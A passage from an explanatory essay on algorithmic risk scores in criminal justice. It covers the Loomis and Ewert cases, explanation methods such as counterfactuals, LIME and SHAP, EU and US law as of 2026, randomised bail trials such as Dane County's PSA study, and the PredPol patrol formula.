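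Loomis argued that using the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair legal procedure, for three reasons. The formula was secret, so he could not check whether the information against him was accurate. The scores described a group, but he had a right to an individual sentence. The tool also took his sex into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, added that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

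### Why the court allowed a secret score

Earlier rulings had given defendants the right to see and respond to the information in a sentencing report. In one of them, a Florida judge imposed a death sentence partly because of information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis was better off than that defendant because he could see the same scores the judge saw, along with 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including his 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

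This is a good answer to doubts about the facts entered into the tool, but it doesn't address how the tool used them. Dutch probation officers, for example, entered correct facts into OxRec for years and still got wrong scores.

Because COMPAS's method was secret, the court also never found out how the tool used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court held that taking sex into account makes scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't show that COMPAS took sex into account properly.

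Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused a request from Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, to file a brief.

The court allowed the scores largely because it restricted their use. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider the scores when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the deciding factor. Judges must also give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack said that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it.

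That line is hard to draw in Loomis's own case. The sentencing judge gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, which sounds like using it to decide on prison. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight.

Any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must now set out these restrictions and warn the judge that:

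- the company has withheld how it weighs the facts and calculates the scores, on the ground that this is proprietary;
- the scores can pick out high-risk groups but cannot show that a particular member is high-risk;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
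- the developers intended the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But a judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin still does not know whether a "high" score there means a 70% or a 40% chance of a new arrest, because only a validation study could show that. The research from other states conflicted, and the court said it was in no position to evaluate it.

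### Secrecy and group data

Disclosing the formula would have resolved Loomis's complaint about secrecy. His lawyer could then have recalculated the scores, seen how much each fact contributed, and argued that a heavily weighted fact was misleading in his case.

Publishing the formula would not have resolved the complaint about group data, because the score would still describe only people who match on the chosen facts. In the state corrections department's own example, which the court quotes, a young, unemployed man who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if he has never been violent.

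If this complaint applied to all statistical prediction, it would bar judges from predicting anything when they sentence, because a judge who infers from 12 arrests that a man will offend again is also generalising from other people. The court answered that a judge combines the score with facts about the individual. The corrections department likewise expects its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases.

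This works only if the judge knows which facts the score already includes. The judge said that the high scores "reinforced" the other factors, including Loomis's history on supervision. But the COMPAS questions covered how often Loomis had returned to custody while on parole and how often he had faced new charges while on probation. The judge may have counted the same history twice, once directly and once through the score. Nobody without the weights could tell how much the score added to what the judge already knew. Secrecy therefore made the group problem worse, though disclosure could not have removed it.

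Loomis has a stronger complaint about punishment than about prediction. As the court recognised, someone's risk of committing another crime has no bearing on how much blame they deserve for the last one. A better or more open formula would not change that.

### Ewert v. Canada

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada considered tools that had not been validated for Indigenous prisoners in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. He challenged five tools for assessing psychopathy or the risk of reoffending, including Static-99 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Prison staff had considered results from some of the tools when making decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole.

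Ewert's expert was Stephen Hart, one of the psychologists who had argued that such tools are nearly useless for individuals. Hart testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or profound. The prison service had known of such concerns since 2000 but had not researched these five tools. It had tested some others and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

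A Canadian statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this only meant keeping proper records, and two of the nine judges agreed. The other seven held that the duty also covered whether a score predicted what it was supposed to predict. The service had breached this duty by failing to check the tools despite having good reason to doubt them, and Ewert did not have to prove that they were wrong. To keep using them, the service had to find out whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

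A full explanation of the tools would not have helped Ewert. Suppose that 40% of non-Indigenous prisoners with a certain score reoffend, but only 25% of Indigenous prisoners with the same score do. The formula is identical for both groups, so nobody could discover the difference by reading it, only by collecting data on who reoffends.

The Wisconsin court required a warning about the lack of a local validation study, while the Supreme Court of Canada held that failing to do the research was itself a breach. The Canadian approach rightly puts the burden on the prison service, which has the records, because a prisoner cannot run the study. But the difference is largely due to the Canadian statute. Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The Canadian court also noted that a tool that underestimates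 a group's risk endangers the public. It declared that the service had broken the law but did not ban the tools.

### What an explanation is for

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that an explanation might serve: justification, recourse and contestability. Justification means showing that an authority is right to use the system at all. It concerns everyone the system scores, and it needs the sort of evidence that was missing in Ewert's case. Recourse means telling a person what to change to get a better result next time. Contestability means letting a person challenge a decision that an authority has already made. To have the decision reviewed, the person only has to show a serious possibility of error rather than prove one.

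Recourse has limited value in criminal justice because much of a reoffending score is based on the person's past. A prisoner can finish a training course but cannot undo an arrest at 15. Offering recourse also means treating the decision as sound and expecting the person to change. Someone contesting a decision thinks it was wrong and should be changed, and the authority may prefer to keep the error hidden.

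In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right on the basis of what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests to the institutions that have power over you and to pursue those interests within their rules. People need to know an institution's rules so they can plan, and how it applied those rules to them so they can object to its mistakes.

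If this is right, reliability alone cannot satisfy the people a system scores, because those it scores wrongly would have no way to show the mistake. Critics reply that explanations are expensive, that institutions seldom explain themselves so fully in other matters, and that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use an explanation. Vredenburgh responds to the last point that case workers could help.

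### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the result, for example "you would have been low-risk if you had had a job". It seems to avoid both of the critics' practical objections, because it is cheap to produce and anyone can understand it. It doesn't even require access to the inside of the model. If x stands for the facts about a person and f for the model, software looks for altered facts x′ that

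minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

In words, it finds the smallest change that produces a different result. Someone has to decide how to measure "smallest", which is hard when the changes are as different as a new job and two fewer arrests.

Huang and Grote argue that these explanations often fail to reveal the error a person needs to find. One of their examples is a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts. The same thing can happen with a risk score. Suppose a formula gives one point for each earlier arrest, three points for being unemployed and four for being under 25, and flags anyone with 10 points or more. An unemployed man of 23 has two earlier arrests, but a clerk has copied another man's three arrests into his file:

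| | Correct facts | Facts in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrests | 2 | 5 |
| Unemployed | 3 | 3 |
| Under 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Total points | 9 | 12 |
| Result | Not flagged | Flagged |

At least three counterfactual explanations of the flag are true. He would not have been flagged if he had had a job (9 points), if he had been 25 (8 points), or if he had had only two arrests (9 points). Only the third would prompt him to say that he has had only two arrests and that his file is wrong. Each explanation changes one fact, so software that looks for the fewest changes would not favor the third. If it gives him the explanation about the job, he may find work, but the incorrect arrest count will still be in his file the next time anyone scores him.

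Showing him the file would reveal the mistake at once. Huang and Grote recommend this for data errors, and the Wisconsin court had it in mind when it pointed to Loomis's 21 questions and answers. Showing someone the file does not help when the software is at fault. A counterfactual explanation from the faulty version of OxRec would have correctly described how that version worked, and a client with a correct file would have had no reason to object.

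Counterfactual explanations make discrimination easier to expose, but only if they change the right traits. A rejected job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were white has strong grounds for complaint. An explanation designed for recourse would leave out her race, because she can't change it, and an authority that chooses which explanation to give can pick one that doesn't reveal discrimination. Some traits may also matter only in combination. A model might still reject a Black woman if either her race or her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Ruling this out means testing seven combinations of changes for three traits with two values each, and 1,023 for ten such traits.

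A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about someone because its data lack a relevant fact about them. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a health model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Being told that he would be low-risk if he ate meat helps him only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

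Their remedy is to let people put their own questions to the model several times, with help from a case worker who knows the system and earlier disputes. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit that this costs money and may not always be worth it. It would also be difficult to apply in court, because they assume that the machine makes the decision alone, whereas Loomis would have had to find out what the formula did and how the judge interpreted the result.

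Some philosophers would rather give up on individual explanations and have independent institutions test models, much as regulators test medicines. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with no role. The two approaches seem complementary in criminal justice, because testing could have helped Ewert but would not reveal that three arrests had been recorded in the wrong man's file.

### Do judges face a lower standard?

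Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. They review evidence that people are often bad at knowing or reporting why they made a decision. When we ask officials to justify a decision, we want their reasons, not an account of what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should give the same kind of explanation, and that demanding to know their inner workings goes too far.

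Loomis's case supports their view of human beings. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which is a counterfactual explanation of a human decision. He may well have been right, but nobody can test this, because he can't sentence Loomis again without having seen the scores.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard can be justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and explain what this means for automated transport.

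There are reasons to hold risk scores to a higher standard than judges. A single formula can repeat one mistake in tens of thousands of cases a year, as OxRec did, while a judge's peculiarities affect only that judge's cases. Judges also face more scrutiny than the comparison suggests. In Wisconsin, failing to explain the reasoning behind a sentence is an error that a higher court can correct. A formula is also easier to open to scrutiny, because anyone with access can change one fact and run it again.

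None of this justifies preferring an unreliable judge to a reliable formula. It is sensible to hold formulas to a higher standard than judges only in disclosure and testing, because a formula can be disclosed and tested more fully than a judge's reasoning can.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. In the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit firm, Dun & Bradstreet, claimed trade secrecy. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

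The court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result, because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it may be enough to say how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses that Huang and Grote describe. But people also have a right to check that the data about them are correct, and such a check would have exposed the three wrong arrests.

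A company can't defeat these rights just by invoking a trade secret. It must disclose the information it claims is secret to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The Wisconsin court let the developer keep its method secret without weighing those interests.

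The judgment therefore requires reasons, but not proof that the score predicts anything. It also has little direct effect on criminal justice, because the GDPR does not cover the work of police and criminal courts. A separate EU directive does, but the information it lets people request does not include the logic of an automated decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

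Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act deals with crime prediction more directly. It bans AI systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Under Article 113, as amended, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

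The ban requires individualised evidence, so it comes closest to Loomis's complaint about groups. It does not require reasons or proof of reliability, and even a very accurate profile would break it. The word "solely" limits its reach, because the Act elsewhere lists tools that assess reoffending not solely through profiling as high-risk, which means that they are lawful but subject to strict rules. A developer might therefore escape the ban by adding a few other facts.

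When an authority uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a score, as Loomis's judge did.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules. It did not set a later date for Article 86, which therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which of these systems count as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then. The requirements for accuracy and testing start on that later date too, so from then on the Act will require both reasons and evidence of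 reliability for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the delay includes AI used in law enforcement.

In August 2025, a committee of the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. Under the rule, if a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the court could admit it only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of them to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. On the usual timetable for changing the federal rules, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

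Rule 707 would require proof that a system is reliable but would not give the affected person a right to reasons, although a party might have to disclose a lot about the system to prove that it works. The rule would not have helped Loomis, because it would bind only federal courts and the federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing either, so the Supreme Court of Wisconsin declined to consider his argument that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence at a trial.

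## Experiments with scores and explanations

Courts that let judges see risk scores expect this to improve decisions, and laws that require explanations rest on the assumption that people can use them to spot a wrong output. Researchers have tested both ideas. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, showing scores to judges changed some of their decisions but not what happened afterwards. In an online experiment, explaining the predictions had no clear benefit.

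### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for an arrested person's age and criminal history. It doesn't use race or sex. It gives the person one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second set of rules combines these results with local policy to recommend either a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires a deposit.

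Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA in 2017 and let researchers test it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them; in odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without it. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

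The trial therefore randomised cases rather than judges. This makes the two groups of defendants comparable, but a judge who has read many printouts may start to judge in line with the formula even in cases without a printout. That would make the effect of the scores look smaller than it is.

The first year produced 1,891 cases. The last row of the table comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations.

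| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

The judge demanded cash bail about equally often in both groups, but followed the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it. Imai and colleagues also found weak evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women. The share of women who had to pay cash bail was 21% without the score and 16% with it, while for men it was 26% and 28%. Only 74 women in the data received cash bail, so the difference may be due to chance.

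Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results, for cases up to the end of 2019. The scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court official running the hearing saw the score, and 58% did when the official did not see it. But 28% of all defendants in the group with scores committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without. The scores also made no significant difference to violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

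Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. One is that the PSA was poor at telling Dane County's defendants apart, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail hardly changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail.

If that estimate is right, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime by changing bail decisions. It could still have kept harmless people out of jail, but in the trial the number of days people spent there did not fall. The trial is therefore good evidence that the PSA did little for this county, but weaker evidence about whether scores in general should be believed.

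On 3 January 2020, four years before the experiment's final results, the county started printing the scores for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Were the decisions better?

Crime rates are a crude measure of a judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead count a decision as correct if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who would then stay out of trouble, or demands cash bail from someone who would not. This measure runs into the selective labels problem again, because when the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond.

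Randomisation gets round this when the aim is only to compare the judge with and without the score. Let s be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of them get one, and the rest face cash bail unnecessarily:

unnecessary cash bail = s − (signature bond and no new arrest)

Nobody knows s, but it should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's figure from the other's. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest when the judge did not see the score, compared with 53.1% when the judge did. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. We can count the other kind of error, a signature bond followed by a new arrest, directly from the records, and it fell from 22.4% to 21.3%.

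The total improvement is less than two percentage points. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error of about seven points either way. The first year's data therefore can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### The score against the judge

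The PSA never decided a case alone, but the trial offers evidence about how well it would have done so. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the printout, the judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, and in the other 89 the reverse happened.

The records show what the 195 people did. Suppose 130 of them had no new arrest. The PSA would then have imposed 130 unnecessary cash bails that the judge avoided. The judge imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the PSA would not have. Even if it was unnecessary for all 89, the PSA would have imposed more unnecessary cash bails than the judge did.

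This reasoning gives a range for the difference between the judge and the PSA rather than an exact figure. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the uncertainty comes from people like the 89, whom the human turned down and the algorithm would have accepted. Combining the two halves of a randomised trial narrows the range, because each half reveals outcomes that the other may not.

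In the published version of their study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) conclude that following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The number of people wrongly given a signature bond did not clearly differ between the two. The judge did better if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which did better.

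Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is at least 2.6 times as bad as a wrong flag. If these are right, the trial is inconclusive about new crime in general. The result for violent crime is firmer, since the judge did better even if a miss is almost three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, according to the 2024 version of the study.

The study also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same decisions, using the facts that the PSA uses. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models. Neither it nor the PSA had the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the judge may have done better partly because of this extra information.

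### Judges who override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, but only 12% of the recommendations to release.

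A judge may override an algorithm simply because the judge is more lenient. Angelova and colleagues separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit a new offence. If only 13 would have failed in these ways had the judge released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, the judge's choices led to three more failures than the algorithm's.

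By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. On average, overriding raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The difference seems to be how they used other information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

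These figures depend on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated this from the records of more lenient judges, who had received similar cases more or less at random. Several versions of the extrapolation gave similar results. But without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

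The two studies can be reconciled, because a score can rank people better than a judge does and still recommend detention too often. In the Dane County cases without a printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge demanded it from 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the results of the PSA's greater harshness as errors, whereas Angelova and colleagues' method removes that harshness.

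The tools and hearings also differed. The city had developed its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times, and the scores were highly predictive of misconduct. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out.

Requiring a human to make the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone checks how that human's overrides turn out. A court that recorded these results could find out which judges do better than its tool. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about overrides suits every judge, because the best judges would do worse if they had to follow the algorithm and most of the others would do better.

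### Why people follow a score

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation that fits the results is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame for a mistake with the algorithm.

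Elections also seem to affect whether judges follow a score's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A score's influence can also fade. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that pretrial detention fell by 8.5% when a Texas county introduced risk scores, but the effect did not last beyond two months.

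For these reasons, frequent agreement between officials and a tool is poor evidence that the tool is right, and it may not even show that the officials believe the tool.

Automation bias is another reason people agree with a machine's prediction. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people made legal judgements based on testimony, before or after seeing an AI system's assessment. When the assessment was wrong, people who judged before seeing it were closer to what the testimony indicated. When it was right, seeing it before judging appeared to help in the first experiment, but the benefit was not statistically significant in the larger second experiment.

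An easy precaution is to have officials record their own view before they see the score. This would let researchers see how often officials later give in to a wrong score, though it wouldn't stop them from doing so. The Dutch probation service did the reverse with OxRec and showed the score first.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

An explanation might help an official decide when to trust a score and when to override it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 300 online participants. Half predicted whether people in the Broward County COMPAS data would reoffend, and the other half whether people in an American census had high incomes. In each half, 50 participants saw no AI prediction, 50 saw a prediction alone, and 50 saw a prediction with an explanation. Each participant judged 50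 people and learned after every answer whether it was correct.

The model was correct in about 69% of the COMPAS cases. Participants without its help were correct in about 64%, and neither seeing its predictions nor seeing explanations significantly improved their accuracy. In the census task, where the model was correct about 84% of the time, participants did better with its predictions than without them, but adding explanations again made no significant difference.

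Participants did notice some of the model's errors, since they followed it less often when it was wrong, though the explanations did not significantly improve this ability either. Only 14 of the 200 participants who saw predictions were more accurate than the model. In the COMPAS task, 10 of the 50 who saw only predictions outperformed it, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. These numbers are too small to show that the explanations did harm.

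The experiment could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points, because each group had 50 people and accuracy varied by about nine points from one participant to another. The COMPAS task also left little room for improvement, because the model was only about five points better than unaided participants. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) describes a review of 136 studies that found machine predictions 10% more accurate than human ones on average. But the reoffending studies in that review that tracked accuracy found the two about equal.

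The participants were also not judges, and they saw only one kind of explanation, a short rule. A current AI system can explain itself in ordinary language and answer questions, which might help people more or merely persuade them more. The result is still a reason to demand evidence before treating an explanation as a safeguard. More recent research gives little reason to assume that explanations will work, since Ferrario and colleagues note that people and AI systems still struggle to do better together than either does alone.

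### How a post-hoc explanation is made

LIME is one of the best-known methods for explaining the output of an opaque model. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain one defendant's score, it creates many slightly altered versions of the defendant's data, for example with one fewer arrest or a different age, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original.

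In symbols, let f be the opaque model and g a simple one, such as a weighted sum of a few facts. For the altered versions z, LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the real person, and the penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g. The weights in g are the explanation. They might show that each extra arrest adds six points to the risk of someone like this.

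Someone has to decide what counts as close, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model gives a defendant with four earlier arrests a 60% risk, and gives these risks if only the number of arrests changes:

| Earlier arrests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A straight line fitted to the versions with three to five arrests is flat, so the explanation would be that the number of arrests makes no difference. A line fitted to all seven versions with equal weight rises by about seven points per arrest. Neither line shows that the model's score jumps at three arrests.

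Alufaisan and colleagues used a related method called anchor LIME, which looks for a rule that keeps the prediction the same even when the other facts change. In this example it could produce the rule that anyone with at least three arrests gets a 60% risk, which is exactly right if no other fact affects the prediction.

### Several explanations of one prediction

Different methods can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Suppose a model flags everyone who is unemployed or has at least three earlier arrests, and a particular man is both. Four common approaches would explain his flag as follows:

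| Approach | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Remove one fact at a time | Neither fact matters, because the flag stays when either is removed |
| SHAP, which averages a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added | Each fact accounts for half of the flag |
| Anchor | Being unemployed is enough for a flag (or, equally, having three arrests is) |
| Counterfactual | He would have needed both a job and fewer arrests |

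All four are true of the model, but they would lead the man's lawyer to different actions. A lawyer who hears that neither fact matters has no reason to check the arrest record. One who sees the anchor about unemployment may not realise that the flag would stay even if the man got a job.

In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note that explanations are almost never unique, and that any explanation simple enough for a person to understand must leave something out. They add that explanation methods rest on different assumptions about what an explanation is, so comparing them may not show which is best. An authority that wants explanations to mean the same thing in every case would have to choose one method in advance.

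Real models are much harder to check than this two-fact example. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises research showing that many popular methods give unstable explanations. It also summarises a proof that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at working out how a neural network behaves. Post-hoc explanations can also make a model look fairer than it is.

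### True to the model and true to the world

Even a stable and accurate explanation describes only the model. Suppose a tool gives higher scores to residents of one neighbourhood, and an explanation correctly identifies this. A defendant can use the explanation to object that the tool penalises people for where they live. But the explanation doesn't show that living there makes anyone more likely to commit a crime, or that moving away would make them less likely to. The police may simply make more arrests there.

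*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, which Oh wrote with Helen Jin, traces this gap to how people test models and explanations. They compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and an explanation with the model, but neither comparison shows what causes the outcomes. At most, the explanation suggests a hypothesis, and even that is worth taking seriously only if existing theory supports it or people have a way to test it.

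The kind of truth that matters depends on what someone wants to do. A prisoner who contests a score needs an explanation that is true to the model, because the model produced the score. A prison that wants to reduce reoffending needs to know what is true of the world, so even if it learns that a model relies heavily on unemployment, it still has to test whether helping prisoners find jobs reduces crime.

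### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who tried with colleagues to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A post-hoc explanation only approximates the model. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected usually can't tell which group they are in. Oh cites later proofs that support part of this argument by showing that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both simple and faithful takes an impractical amount of computation.

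Simple formulas predicted reoffending about as well as more complicated tools on both the Catalan prison data and the COMPAS data, so the usual objection that simple models predict less well is weak here. When the inputs are a short list of facts about a person, there seems little reason to use an opaque model and then explain it.

However, an interpretable model does not guarantee good decisions. OxRec's formula was public, but its users still relied on wrong scores for years. Judges may also fail to notice when a readable formula is wrong about someone. Whether they notice is an empirical question, similar to the one Alufaisan and colleagues tested for post-hoc explanations.

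Oh defends post-hoc methods by arguing that science often makes progress with simplifications that are not strictly true. An approximate explanation can be valuable if researchers acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests. He adds that methods designed for a specific task can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones.

This is a reasonable defence of their use in research, but it applies poorly to a bail hearing. Oh limits the defence to scientific models that researchers can access, which excludes a proprietary tool like COMPAS. The defence also relies on later experiments to rule out bad explanations, but a judge has to decide within minutes, and nobody will run an experiment on the defendant's score.

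Post-hoc methods are more useful to the people who build and audit a system, especially one that works with images or other data for which no simple model performs well. If an explanation suggests that a network relies on the background of a photograph, a developer can change the background and see whether the output changes. If it does, the developer has direct evidence of the fault and no longer needs to trust the explanation.

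## PredPol: forecasting where crime will happen

PredPol was an American program that picked out city blocks for police to patrol each day. It scored places rather than people. Its founders published the formula, so forecasts were easy to explain, but checking their accuracy was much harder. A patrol can prevent the crime that would have confirmed a forecast, and it can also discover crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded.

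### A formula from seismology

An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while. Some crimes follow a similar pattern, perhaps because a burglar who has found an easy target comes back. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculate an expected rate of crime for each one:

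rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's usual rate, which the program estimates from the past year's crime reports. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime in the square, where t is the number of days since that crime. On average, each crime triggers θ further crimes, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose a square usually has 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary immediately raises the expected rate to 0.03 a day. After a week it is down to about 0.02, and after a month it is almost back to normal.

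The program ranked the squares every morning and marked the top 20 in each police division on a map for the patrols. Because the cutoff was a rank rather than a level of risk, officers got 20 squares even on days when crime was unlikely in all of them.

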